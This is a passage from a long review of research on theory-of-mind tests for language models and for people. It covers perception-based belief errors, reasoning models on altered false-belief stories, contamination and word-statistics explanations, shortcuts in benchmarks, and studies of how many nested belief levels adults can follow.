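Yet the added sentence supplies much of the answer, because once Anna has recognised the ice cream, the model no longer has to work out what she knows. Pi and colleagues argue that the step from looking to recognising is arguably part of theory of mind, so this failure can't be cleanly separated from belief reasoning. The same step may also explain why GPT-4 could solve 90% of Kosinski's contents tasks, including the controls, but fail here. In Kosinski's controls Sam looks inside the bag, whereas Ullman left readers to work out that she could see the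 popcorn.

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) split the problem at nearly the same point. They tested eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, on ToMi and on FANToM, a set of conversations that people leave and rejoin. The models first had to list who had perceived each sentence of a story or conversation. On average, they were right about 78% of the sentences in ToMi and 93% in FANToM. Most models did about equally well on true-belief and false-belief cases.

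The researchers then gave the models a correct list and asked the usual belief questions. With the list, a reader would only have to check which events the character witnessed. But the models did about as well as they had without it, except on ToMi's true-belief stories, where it helped. On ToMi's false-belief stories, GPT-4 Turbo got 72% right with the list, and Claude 3 Sonnet got 38%.

Finally, Jung and colleagues removed every event that the character had not perceived. All five models they tested this way then scored between 97% and 99% on the false-belief stories. The researchers interpret the improvement as evidence that the models are weak at "inhibitory control", the ability to ignore information irrelevant to the task. Psychologists associate this ability with children's success on false-belief tests.

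That interpretation fits the false-belief scores, but removing the events also changes the task. Without the move, the character's belief matches everything the model has read, so the model can answer by naming the object's location. Distraction also can't be the whole explanation, because four of the five models did worse on the true-belief stories after the removal, even though the characters had seen almost everything and there was little to remove. GPT-4o dropped from 85% to 66%.

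When the unseen parts of the conversations were removed, GPT-4o's score on false beliefs rose from about 1% to 57%. The model got credit only if it correctly answered five kinds of question about the same piece of information. It still found the conversations hard, so some of its difficulty must have had another cause.

In the two experiments, models of that generation could often work out who was present, and GPT-4 could use a character's knowledge once the story stated it. Much of the trouble was in the step between, because the models were much less reliable at inferring what a character knew from whether that character was present.

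### Newer models and extended thinking

Ullman expected later models to pass his altered tests. He refused to supply a larger set because developers could train a model on it without anyone learning what the model had understood, and he apologised in a footnote for publishing even eight. He also thought that passing would not settle whether a model has a theory of mind, because people judge behaviour partly by what produced it. For example, someone who hears "have a nice day" from a recording is entitled to ignore it.

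*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) uses a newly written story for each of Ullman's changes, to avoid stories that models might have seen in training. In one, Jake finds a box of children's toys with "nike shoes" on the label. In another, Adu leaves a flower somewhere and Lin moves it while Adu is at school. The researchers tested GPT-5 with its reasoning set to high, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini, and Claude with and without extended thinking. All of these are reasoning models from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't cover the strongest models of late 2026.

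Each story had two questions. A model earned one point for a correct answer with a sound explanation, and half a point if it came close or corrected itself when asked why. The table shows the total points for the two questions.

| Change to the story | GPT-5 | Claude, thinking | Claude, no thinking | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| See-through box with a wrong label | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
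| Character cannot read | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Friend has told him the contents | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Character wrote the label himself | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Transparent containers, object moved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Object on the containers, then moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Character learns of the move by phone | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |

The models now handle most of the changes that davinci-003 failed on. The label, the friend's warning and the phone call cause few errors, and some of those errors have little to do with beliefs. In the new story about reading, Jake comes to a road sign he can't read, and the model has to say which way he will turn. GPT-5 got no points for that question, but nothing in the story gives Jake a reason to prefer either direction. DeepSeek R1 lost half a point on the story about the friend. It worked out that Jake knew the box contained toys,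 but then treated the statement it had to judge, that he was delighted, as a fact of the story.

Extended thinking seems to help, since Claude earned 10 of the 14 points with it and 7 without. Without it, Claude first answered that a label Jake had written himself would override his memory of filling the box, then changed its mind when asked why. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach but does not give them a new kind of social understanding. The half credit Claude received for correcting itself when questioned supports that reading, but 14 questions are too few to establish it. The researchers report no scores for the question about the person who moved the object, the change on which GPT-4 had scored 68.8%.

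Models still make errors on two changed versions of the story. No model got any points when the flower sat in plain view on top of a suitcase, and only GPT-5 got partial credit when it was in an aquarium. Claude went through the events of the suitcase story, called it a classic false-belief task, and concluded that Adu would look on the chest where he had left the flower. De Haan and colleagues suggest that readers solve these stories by picturing the room, which language models may be unable to do.

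However, the same models mostly coped with the see-through shoe box, so transparency alone can't be the obstacle. The wording may matter more. The shoe-box story states that you can see what is inside, but the flower stories never mention what Adu sees when he walks in. Ullman had John look around the room in his version with the cat on the containers. De Haan and colleagues left that sentence out, but they did include the statement that Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away. Some readers might well answer "on the chest", and the researchers didn't test the new stories on people. Until somebody does, the remaining errors are weaker evidence of a deficit than the scores of zero suggest.

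A larger set of questions, a paraphrased version of ToMi, provides stronger evidence that reasoning models over-apply the classic pattern. De Haan and colleagues reproduce scores on it that Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues published in 2025. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length before answering, did worse on the false-belief questions, answering 38.5% of them correctly and 80.5% of the true-belief ones.

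With more reasoning, o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, became more inclined to attribute false beliefs but no more accurate overall. From low to high effort, its score rose from 62.5% to 99.5% on false-belief questions and fell from 65.5% to 28.5% on true-belief questions, so its average stayed at 64%. The full o1 model did not show this trade-off. Its true-belief score rose from 37% to 49% with more effort, while its false-belief score stayed above 95%. Some of the gap between true-belief and false-belief scores may come from the questions, since other researchers have found and corrected wrong answers in the original ToMi. But on a test with only false-belief stories, o3-mini at high effort would have scored almost perfectly.

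## Could word statistics or remembered stories explain the answers?

Many of the errors on altered stories look like a habit learned from the training text. That text could also supply correct answers in two ways, which people often confuse. It may contain the same story, or one with the same plot and different names, and the model may repeat the answer. Or the model may have learned general regularities of language that give the right answer in new stories. For example, characters in stories usually look for things where they last put them. A model that had learned this could answer that Ben will look for his cake in the tin without tracking what Ben saw.

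A new story rules out memory of that particular story. It does not rule out a regularity, which carries over to new stories.

### Checking for remembered stories

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, appear in a model's training text. The direct check is to search that text, but outsiders can't when the developer keeps it private. Researchers therefore mostly write new stories, as Kosinski did, though his still followed the familiar plots of the classic tests. New stories also stop being a safe test once they are online, because they can end up in the next model's training text.

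*Explore Theory-of-Mind* (Sclar, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes ExploreToM, a program that can write new stories on demand and vary the plot as well as the names. A language model first proposes a setting, with characters, rooms, objects and topics of conversation. The program then builds a plot from a fixed list of actions. Characters can enter or leave a room, move an object, change it (such as by salting an apple), or talk in private or in front of everyone present. A character may also watch an event in secret, or miss one while looking at a phone.

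Each action has rules for updating the facts and the characters' beliefs. If Beth salts the apple after Anne has left the kitchen, the program records that the apple is salted, that Beth knows this and that Anne doesn't. It derives the questions and correct answers from these records, without a language model. In a check of 100 questions, human answers matched the program's 99% of the time.

ExploreToM also searches for plots that a chosen model gets wrong. It adds three actions at a time and asks the model questions about the story so far. To decide which partial story *s* to continue, it looks for the lowest value of

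f(s) = g(s) + h(s)

Here g(s) is the model's accuracy on the questions, and h(s) is a small penalty for stories that are unlikely to meet the researchers' requirements, such as a given number of characters. The program estimates the penalty by trying random continuations. This procedure, called A* search, favours stories on which the model's accuracy is already low.

Sclar and colleagues ran the search with 18 combinations of permitted actions. On the worst combination for each model, GPT-4o answered 9% of the first-order questions correctly, while Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral, two models with public weights, answered none correctly. Because these figures come from a search for failures, they don't show how well the models do on ordinary stories. GPT-4o scored 77% on another combination. In a random sample that also included second-order questions, it got 61% right on stories selected to defeat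 it and 68% on stories selected to defeat Llama. The 68% is the fairer figure because those stories weren't selected based on GPT-4o's own mistakes.

Low scores on new plots would be expected if earlier successes had depended on familiar ones. But the new plots are also harder to follow, with up to 15 actions. GPT-4o answered 37% of questions correctly when every character would give the same answer, compared with 58% when the answer depended on the character. Sclar and colleagues conclude that the models struggle even to keep track of events. A tendency to attribute false beliefs could produce the same pattern, because a question that every character would answer the same way is much like a true-belief control. To measure the effect of contamination alone, researchers would need old and new stories of equal difficulty.

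### Comparing GPT-3's probabilities with people's answers

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, used GPT-3 (davinci-002) to test how much a model could learn about beliefs just from predicting text. They wrote 12 new stories in 16 versions each. In one story, Sean puts a book in a box, and Anna moves it to a basket either while he watches or while he is in the kitchen. The story ends with "Sean thinks the book is in the" or "Sean goes to get the book from the". Every version mentions each place twice, and they balanced which place comes first and which last. A model therefore can't succeed by counting mentions or by always choosing the place mentioned last.

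For each version, they calculated the log-odds of the box versus the basket, log p(box) − log p(basket). A positive number means GPT-3 favoured the box, where the book started. The log-odds shifted towards the basket when Sean had watched the move, as they should. GPT-3 favoured the right place in 74.5% of the versions.

The researchers also gave one version each to 1,156 people recruited online. They kept 613, who were right 82.7% of the time. Most of the others had failed questions that checked whether they knew where the object was at the start and at the end. Without exclusions, accuracy was 55.8%, and among everyone who named one of the two places it was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3. Three quarters of the wrong answers to the checking questions named neither place, so many of the people who failed them had probably not read the story. The 82.7% figure is therefore the better estimate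 of what attentive adults can do, but GPT-3 scored lower than people only when these participants were excluded.

Trott and colleagues then asked whether GPT-3's probabilities could account for the human answers. They fitted a statistical model that predicted each person's answer from GPT-3's log-odds and the wording of the story. Adding whether Sean had seen the move improved the predictions considerably (χ² = 30.4, p < 0.001), so people were responding to what Sean knew in a way that GPT-3's probabilities did not reflect.

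That leftover effect could come from an inborn capacity, experience with other people, or simply better reading. It might also be smaller with a stronger model. Because davinci-002 had extra training on instructions, its results don't reflect learning from text alone. The original davinci, without that training, produced the right word for 60.4% of the versions, compared with 73.4% for davinci-002.

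### Forty-one models and the word "thinks"

A single model, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, is a narrow basis for conclusions about language in general. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 41 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families. They avoided closed models because their developers often disclose neither the size nor the training text, which makes contamination almost impossible to detect.

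Fourteen of the 41 models (34%) responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. Average accuracy was 56.4%, not far above guessing. Larger models did better, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The amount of training text and extra training on instructions made no reliable difference after controlling for size. Versions of OLMo 2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the best scores, at 74.5%, and one of them had no instruction training. This resolves part of the worry about davinci-002, since learning to predict text was enough to match it.

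No model accounted for the whole human effect. Whether the character had seen the move still helped predict people's answers after the researchers controlled for any model's probabilities. Seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, scored no higher than 73.4%. The stories had been public since the first study, so the newer models might have seen them in training, but if so, it gave them no visible advantage. The study did not test the strongest closed models, so it can't show whether the gap persists in them.

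The wording of the last sentence also affected the answers. Both people and models were more likely to name the old place after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", even though John's knowledge was the same. Unlike "knows", "thinks" does not imply that what follows is true, and speakers often choose it when they doubt the belief they are reporting. The size of this effect in people was at the 49th percentile of the effects found in the models. Trott and colleagues conclude that language statistics could in principle account for people's response to "thinks" but not for their full response to what John has seen.

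This may explain a detail of Ullman's results. In all eight of his altered stories, davinci-003 gave the wrong answer a higher probability when the prompt was about what the character believed than when it was about what the character would eat or where he would look. The belief verb in the prompt may have added to the model's tendency to attribute false beliefs.

### When the sensitivity appears during training

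OLMo 2 and Pythia are unusual because their developers published copies saved at many points in training. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) used these copies to track performance on the same 192 passages during training.

Models needed both many parameters and a lot of training text to succeed. The Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, scored no better than guessing, even with 12 billion parameters. Neither did the smallest OLMo 2 model, which has 1 billion parameters, after 4 trillion tokens. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in training.

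The improvement was uneven. Averaged over the copies saved during training, OLMo 2 13B answered 68% of the false-belief stories correctly when the last sentence contained "thinks" and 30% when it didn't. On true-belief stories the figures were 50% and 78%. Adding "thinks" made the model choose the old place more often, by 38 percentage points on false-belief stories and 28 on true-belief stories. The character's absence during the move had a smaller effect in the same direction, 18 points with "thinks" and 8 without. These averages include copies from before the model had learned much, but its accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks" also dropped suddenly late in training. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that true-belief and false-belief scores diverged as OLMo 2 trained. Small versions scored lower on the false-belief stories, and larger ones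 scored lower on the true-belief stories.

Rivière and colleagues also tested whether OLMo 2 13B had tracked the events. The model learned to report the object's starting and final locations before it improved on questions about beliefs. Children would presumably learn these skills in the same order, but learners tend to get easier questions right first, regardless of how they arrive at their answers.

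Other answers were inconsistent. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. In such stories, the model could identify who had moved the object, but when asked where that person thinks it is, it favoured the old location. It made this mistake more often when the other character had missed the move, as if it had attributed David's ignorance to Marta. It also could not identify who had first placed the object, although it was best at tracking that character's beliefs. Working out beliefs from what each character did and saw would require that information. The model seems instead to have learned several partial regularities that point to the right answer in many of the stories.

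### Training on the puzzles themselves

Researchers can also deliberately train a model on theory-of-mind puzzles and then test it on others. If the model has learned to reason about beliefs, it should do better on unfamiliar tests too. Several teams have done this with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program rewards correct answers.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Theory of Mind Benchmarks Need Explicit Human-like Reasoning in Language Models?*, trained Qwen-2.5 models of several sizes on ExploreToM and on puzzles like those in Hi-ToM, a set of template-written stories with questions up to order four. They left the fourth-order questions out of training and tested the models on them. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, rose from 24% to 86% on these questions, while GPT-4o scored 46%. But the smaller models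 had almost stopped reasoning. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses became 88% shorter as its Hi-ToM score doubled. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce correct answers without any reasoning, worked about as well. The largest models wrote coherent accounts of who believed what, but solving the puzzles evidently did not require them.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, found that Qwen-2.5-7B did better on deeper questions after training on Hi-ToM's first three orders. It scored 73% on first-order questions, 78% on second-order, 87% on third-order and 94% on fourth-order, which it had not been trained on. This is strange because deeper questions should be harder, as they were for the model before training.

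Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, identified a rule that could produce this. If the question is where Nathan thinks Emma thinks Jack thinks the beans are, the rule is to name the place where the beans were when Nathan left and ignore Emma and Jack. This rule correctly answers 95% of Hi-ToM's questions and 99% of its third- and fourth-order questions. To find such rules, the researchers asked a language model to propose them from a sample of puzzles, then ran each rule as a program on other puzzles. With this method and a check for telltale wording, they found shortcuts in four of eight test sets, including ExploreToM. New stories generated by a program can therefore still share a pattern that a model can exploit.

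The table shows how Qwen-2.5-7B did on tests it had not trained on, before and after reinforcement learning with written reasoning. OpenToM consists of longer stories about moved objects, and ToMATO consists of conversations with questions about beliefs, intentions and feelings.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM style to order three, ExploreToM | Hi-ToM style, order four | 28.8% | 82.8% |
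| Lu and colleagues | Hi-ToM style to order three, ExploreToM | ToMi | 54.7% | 74.0% |
| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM to order three | Hi-ToM, order four | 34.2% | 94.2% |
| Sarangi and Salam | Hi-ToM to order three | OpenToM | 59.2% | 59.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | ExploreToM | Hi-ToM | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ToMATO | 67.5% | 70.4% |
| Zhong and colleagues | OpenToM | ExploreToM | 62.0% | 71.0% |

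The largest gains are on new questions with the same design as the training puzzles. The gains can fail to carry over even to a new question format. Sarangi and Salam trained a model that reached 91.5% on yes-or-no questions about FANToM's conversations, but it did no better than before training when it had to list which characters knew something.

The results from OpenToM are more encouraging. Zhong and colleagues had found no shortcuts in it, and training on it improved scores on both ToMATO and ExploreToM, although the gain on ToMATO was small and ExploreToM has shortcuts of its own. They also made small changes to OpenToM's stories that reversed the right answer, such as changing "like" to "dislike". A model trained only on correct answers fell from 83% to 66% on the changed stories, while the model trained with reasoning fell from 89% to 81%, so some of what it learned depended on the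 relevant details.

Training on puzzles from the same source can also have different effects on other tests. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ExploreToM, and its Hi-ToM score rose from 30% to 59%, whereas Qwen's fell after another team trained it on puzzles from ExploreToM. The teams used different models and training samples, and nobody has established which difference mattered. All the trained models were small, so these experiments are better evidence about the puzzles than about what a leading model could learn.

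### Is language a rival explanation or a way of learning?

Children learn about minds partly from hearing people talk. They hear verbs such as "know" and "believe", and sentences such as "Mary thought that Fred went to the movies", which can be true even if Fred stayed at home. Trott and colleagues tested GPT-3 because some psychologists think this exposure helps people develop the ability to reason about what others believe. If so, the fact that a model learned from language isn't by itself evidence that it lacks this ability.

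But a ten-year-old has heard perhaps 30 to 110 million words, while GPT-3 was trained on more than 200 billion. Its success therefore doesn't show that a child could learn the same thing from words alone. Children also hear words while watching and dealing with the people the words describe, which may let them learn more from each sentence.

Saying that a model learned an ability from word statistics explains only where the ability came from. To compete with the claim that the model tracks beliefs, an explanation has to describe what the model does instead, such as naming the place where the beans were when Nathan left. A model could in principle learn from text to track characters' beliefs, as Kosinski suggested, but ordinary text may rarely require this. When Sclar and colleagues generated simple stories at random, at least 78% contained no question on which the characters' beliefs differed.

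Research on animals offers a way to tell the two apart. Trott and colleagues cite the philosopher Marta Halina, who proposed testing an animal with many different reasons why another individual can't see, such as closed eyes, a screen or a turned head. An animal that responds to all of them in the same way probably has more than a separate rule for each. OLMo 2 13B falls short of this standard, since it could name the person who had moved the object and still predict that she would look in the old place.

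*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* proposes a more direct experiment, which is to train a model on text after removing stories in the format of the classic test. If the model still responded to what characters had seen, it could not have learned this from the test, though it might have learned it from the many other stories about mistaken people.

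## How many levels of nested belief can people follow?

To say that a language model follows nested beliefs as well as an adult, we need to know how well adults follow them, and psychologists have reached very different answers. Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, gave the same people two pairs of stories, each with a fifth-order question. The participants answered 80% of the questions correctly with the first pair and 17% with the second.

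### The Imposing Memory Task

The first pair came from the Imposing Memory Task, which Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall introduced in 1998 and which Dunbar and others have revised several times. Participants hear or read short stories about complicated social situations, then judge statements true or false or choose between two versions of a statement. Some statements concern what the characters think and want, at increasing levels of nesting, and others test memory for the facts.

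*Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Valle, Massaro and colleagues, 2015) gives examples from the version used with 110 Italian teenagers and young adults. At the first level, participants choose whether Sam wanted to go to the post office for a stamp or a tax disc. At the fifth level, they have to follow what John thought Pamela thought he wanted her to find out about Sara's wishes.

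Researchers usually conclude from this task that adults manage about five levels. *Something to talk about*, by Krems, Dunbar and Neuberg, summarises the evidence as showing that almost all adults are comfortable at the fourth level, many can manage the fifth, and only about 20% can cope with more. The person answering counts as the first level, so the usual limit of five levels corresponds to order four.

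Valle and colleagues don't count the respondent, so their levels are the same as orders. Their participants averaged 99% at order one, 97% at order two, and 84–87% at orders three to five. Guessing would give 50%. Scores didn't keep falling after order three, as they should have if every extra layer added work.

The same participants found order three much harder in a false-belief story about three brothers. Marked on both their answer and their explanation, they averaged 0.40 out of 1.5, compared with 0.87 for the order-two question about the same story. Order-three scores on the two tests were only weakly correlated (r = 0.20), and the correlation was no longer reliable once Valle and colleagues allowed for working memory and language comprehension. Two tests with the same number of layers may therefore measure largely different abilities.

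### Seven layers on film

In *The ease and extent of recursive mindreading, across implicit and explicit tasks*, O'Grady, Kliesch and colleagues (2015) obtained a full set of the task's questions from Dunbar and found five kinds of fault in them. In 13 of the 50 questions about mental states, the chain was actually several short ones joined together. One question, counted as four layers deep, consisted of separate claims about what Simon imagined other people wanted, none with more than two layers. Seven other questions could not be answered from the story. One was whether Henry wanted to play a trick, but the story gave only his colleagues' opinions about that.

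A few questions, mostly factual ones, had an option that participants could spot because it mentioned something that wasn't in the story. The other two faults affected the comparison between factual and mental questions. The factual questions had simpler grammar and nothing equivalent to a belief inside a belief. Participants could therefore score lower on the mental questions because they were harder to read.

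Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them, since a broken chain makes a question easier than its labelled level and missing information can make a question unanswerable. O'Grady and colleagues suspected that, on balance, the task had understated adults' ability.

They wrote four new stories and filmed each one twice, once acted out and once told by a narrator. Sixty-six students in Edinburgh could watch each story as often as they liked. The students then saw pairs of short clips, again acted or narrated, and chose the one that fitted the story. The questions went up to order seven.

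In one story, John has a crush on a colleague, Sheila, who has noticed but acts normally so he won't know she has. Her friend Amy knows about the plan. At order five, the students had to decide whether Amy knows that Sheila intends John to think she hasn't realised he likes her. At order seven, they had to decide whether Amy wants Victor, Sheila's husband, to know that Amy knows this. The control questions nested relationships instead of mental states, such as "the best friend of the assistant of the boss of Sheila's supervisor".

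The students chose correctly about 90% of the time. Their accuracy did not measurably fall between order one and order seven, and they did about as well on mental states as on relationships, but they became less confident as the questions about mental states got deeper. O'Grady and colleagues compare this ability to vision, which is complicated to describe but takes people no effort.

They also argue that the students must have worked through every layer, because the two clips often differed only in whether the first person in the chain knew the rest. They reason that a viewer who doesn't know what Sheila intends can't tell whether Amy knows it. But in the question about Amy, both options take Sheila's plan for granted. A viewer who remembers only that Amy knows the secret can choose "knows" without working out what John thinks. This shortcut takes about as much effort at order six as at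 order three, so it would produce the same flat scores as an effortless ability.

### Answers from part of the chain

Wilson and colleagues found a problem with partial-chain answers throughout the earlier tests. A partial-chain answer is one that somebody reaches by working through only part of a nested question. Suppose Amy and Ben both missed the cake being moved from the tin to the fridge, and neither has any reason to think the other saw it. The answer to "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?" is "the tin", but so is the answer to "Where does Ben think the cake is?" Somebody could therefore answer the first question correctly without considering Amy.

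Their main example comes from a version of the Imposing Memory Task that Nathan Oesch and Robin Dunbar published in 2017. Frank shares a house with Betty and Brian, who send him to do the weekly shopping. Betty reminds him that she wants only free-range or organic food and writes him a list, which he leaves at home. Participants then judge whether a statement with nine nested mental states is true or false. The statement, which is false, starts with what Frank realised Betty wanted Brian to think and ends with Betty's wish about the food.

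Wilson and colleagues wrote out all 16 ways of shortening the chain. Eight keep the first one to eight mental states, and eight keep the last one to eight. Fourteen of the 16 shortened statements are false, as is the full statement, so somebody who followed only three levels from either end would still get the nine-level question right. One of the 14 is debatable, because Frank presumably did realise, after Betty reminded him, that she wanted free-range food. Excluding it would leave 13.

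According to Wilson and colleagues, more than half of the questions used by Oesch and Dunbar and by O'Grady and colleagues had similar problems. Other questions had unclear pronouns or came with stories that did not make clear what the characters knew about each other.

Wilson and colleagues also had a mathematical reason to doubt the high scores. Imagine two people playing hide-and-seek with two possible hiding places. There are four simple beliefs to consider, because each player can think of either place. If each player may also have a belief about the other's belief, there are eight combinations, and every further layer doubles the number. In general, the number of combinations is

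A × L × (A × L − L)^(R − 1)

where A is the number of people, L the number of places (or other things they might believe) and R the number of layers. The first layer can be any of the A people with any of the L beliefs. Each later layer brings in anyone except the person just named, again with any of the L beliefs, which multiplies the total by (A − 1) × L, or A × L − L. With two players, two places and five layers, this gives 4 × 2⁴ = 64. With the three housemates, two possible beliefs and nine layers, it gives 6 × 4⁸ = 393,216.

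These numbers overstate what a reader has to do. The shopping question specifies whose mental state comes at each layer, which leaves 2⁹ = 512 of the 393,216 combinations. Someone who has followed the story doesn't need to list even those. Wilson and colleagues accept that earlier researchers may never have meant that people consider every combination. But if people don't, researchers still need to explain how they reach the right answer, and partial chains are one possible explanation.

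### Stories that expose a partial chain

To find out, Wilson and colleagues wrote two stories in which most of the shortened questions have different answers from the full one. In one of them, Peter leaves his drawing in a box in the garden and goes indoors to the toilet. His sister Mary hides it behind a bush while Mum, Dad and Gran watch. The wind then blows it under the car when Mary isn't looking. Mum goes to answer the door, and Dad tells Mary to put the drawing in the kitchen. Gran goes in with her and suggests the study instead. But Mary meets Peter, and they leave it on a shelf in the living room. After she has gone, Peter hides it in his bedroom.

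The question is where Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks the picture is. The table shows the intended answer to the whole question and to every shortened version.

| Part of the chain | Where the picture is |
|---|---|
| Gran thinks | the study |
| Dad thinks Gran thinks | the kitchen |
| Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | under the car |
| Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks | behind the bush |
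| **Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks Gran thinks** | **the little box** |
| Peter thinks | his bedroom |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks | the living room |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks | the little box |
| Peter thinks Mary thinks Mum thinks Dad thinks | the little box |

Participants chose from the seven places in the table. Two of the eight shortened versions still lead to the right place, so the new questions are better than the old ones but still imperfect.

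Wilson and colleagues recruited 76 people online for their first study and analysed the answers of 66, excluding those who failed attention checks or took an unusually short or long time. Everyone read two of Oesch and Dunbar's stories and then the two new ones. Each story had one fifth-order question with seven possible answers, so guessing would be right 14% of the time. The story stayed on the screen while people answered. Half the participants could earn a $4 bonus by answering every question correctly.

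The bonus made no reliable difference. Participants scored 74% without it and 84% with it on the old stories, and 23% without it and 11% with it on the new ones. The high scores on the old stories can't be due to guessing, but participants could have earned them by following only part of the chain. In one old story, a chef named Gavin is rude to the other applicants for a job. The right answer to a five-layer question about him is that he should be less condescending, which is also what Sophie, the last person in the chain, thinks.

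Having to read the old stories first might have tired or confused people, so a second study, with 74 new recruits, used only the new stories, slightly rewritten to make the answers clearer. Of the 60 people whose answers counted, the half who received no special help got 15% right, about the same as guessing.

The other half could earn £10 for a perfect score and were encouraged to take their time and use pen and paper. They practised on a version of the story about John, Mary and the ice-cream van. They also built up to the full question one layer at a time, starting with where Gran thinks the picture is and then adding Dad, Mum, Mary and Peter. This group got 45% of the order-five questions right.

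Some adults can therefore follow five layers when they have a method and a reason to persist. The study can't show which kind of help mattered, because the same people received all of it. Some of the improvement may also have come from elimination, because each of the five questions had a different answer. Participants didn't know this and received no feedback, but any who guessed it would have had only three places left to choose from at the end.

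The new stories may also understate people's ability. Even with help, participants made mistakes at order two, which many children of five or six can manage in simpler stories. Wilson and colleagues attribute this to the number of characters, places and events that an order-five question requires, so people may answer wrongly because the plot is hard to keep track of. Length alone doesn't explain the mistakes, because the story about the drawing is about as long as the old ones, and only 7 of 30 people without help got it right.

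The intended answer is also open to argument. Peter knows that the adults were sitting in the garden and that Mary later had his drawing, so he might well suppose that they saw her take it from the box. Still, the group's total of 45% implies that 19 of the 30 people with help chose the box, so most careful readers apparently found the intended reasoning natural enough. On the other new story, about a prawn cocktail in a restaurant kitchen, only 8 of 30 gave the intended answer.

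### Is it easier in real life?

Those who think people can follow deeply nested beliefs can reply that nobody talks like the question about Peter's drawing. People seldom have to track five relatives who each missed a different event, and a sentence with five verbs of thinking is hard to read whatever it is about. O'Grady and colleagues therefore filmed acted scenes, expecting people to do better when they watched a social situation than when they heard it described.

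Their results support this only in part. Acted stories did not raise scores overall, and accuracy was lowest when students watched an acted story and then chose between narrated clips. The best evidence for an advantage is indirect. Students replayed the clips more often as the order rose, except when the clips were acted and concerned mental states. This suggests that acted clips with more levels of mental states were no harder to follow. It doesn't show that students represented every level, since they may only have needed to notice that Victor was behaving like someone who knew about the crush.

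Another argument for deep recursion comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of communication, in which a speaker intends the listener to recognise that the speaker intends to tell them something. If Grice is right, ordinary conversation already involves several layers, and people handle it without effort. Critics reply that understanding speech may not require reasoning about all these intentions. Some supporters of the argument think people have a specialised mental system for communication. If so, the puzzles about drawings and prawn cocktails might reveal little about that system, as Wilson and colleagues acknowledge, but success in conversation would not show that people can reason five layers deep about anything else.

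Krems and colleagues looked for signs of a limit in everyday talk by having research assistants ask 175 groups on a university campus what they had just been saying. Groups discussing what an absent person thought or wanted averaged 2.3 members. Groups that mentioned an absent person without discussing their thoughts averaged 3.1, and groups talking about nobody absent averaged 3.4. A similar pattern appeared in ten of Shakespeare's plays. Krems and colleagues conclude that keeping track of what an absent person thinks or wants uses mental capacity that could have gone to another speaker.

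That is one possible explanation, but people may also prefer smaller groups when they gossip. The study also counted speakers rather than nested beliefs. Four people can hold a conversation while each thinks about the other three one at a time, which never requires more than order one.

Wilson and colleagues think that real life may be easier because people can often get by with only part of the chain, and the old test questions may have been realistic in that respect. Someone thanking a bus driver needn't consider what the driver thinks about their intentions. When the full chain does matter, people may reach it in stages. A novel or play can establish that Mary has deceived Peter well before anyone else finds out, so the reader can treat the deception as a known fact and add one more person's view of it. The group that built up to the order-five question in steps had similar help.

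People who score higher on the Imposing Memory Task also tend to have larger circles of friends. Defenders can cite this link, but it could exist even if the task measures something other than how many levels people can follow, such as their interest in others. The experiments don't rule out that people can follow five levels in familiar surroundings. But the evidence that this ability is widespread came mostly from questions people could answer without it, and unaided scores fell close to chance when Wilson and colleagues removed most of the shortcuts.

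### What "adult level" can mean

Street and colleagues modelled their test on the Imposing Memory Task. Their test has true-or-false statements about seven new stories, with equal numbers of true and false statements at each order. Even with this balance, a person or model can answer correctly after following only part of a chain of beliefs, because with only two possible answers, the shortened statement will often have the same answer as the full one.

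Each participant in that comparison judged one statement, and Street and colleagues recorded the majority's answer as the human answer, so the human score isn't that of a typical adult either. If 60% of participants judged each statement correctly, the human score would be 100%. This sets a higher standard for models but hides how many individual adults answered incorrectly.

A model that answered 80% of order-five questions correctly would match the average adult on Oesch and Dunbar's stories and do far better than an unaided adult on the revised ones. A model that uses extended thinking can write out each character's belief before it answers, so it is fairer to compare it with the people who had time, paper and a method, and scored 45%, than with those who scored 15%. On the revised stories, a model could match unaided adults by picking answers at random.

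## How do language models score on higher-order questions?

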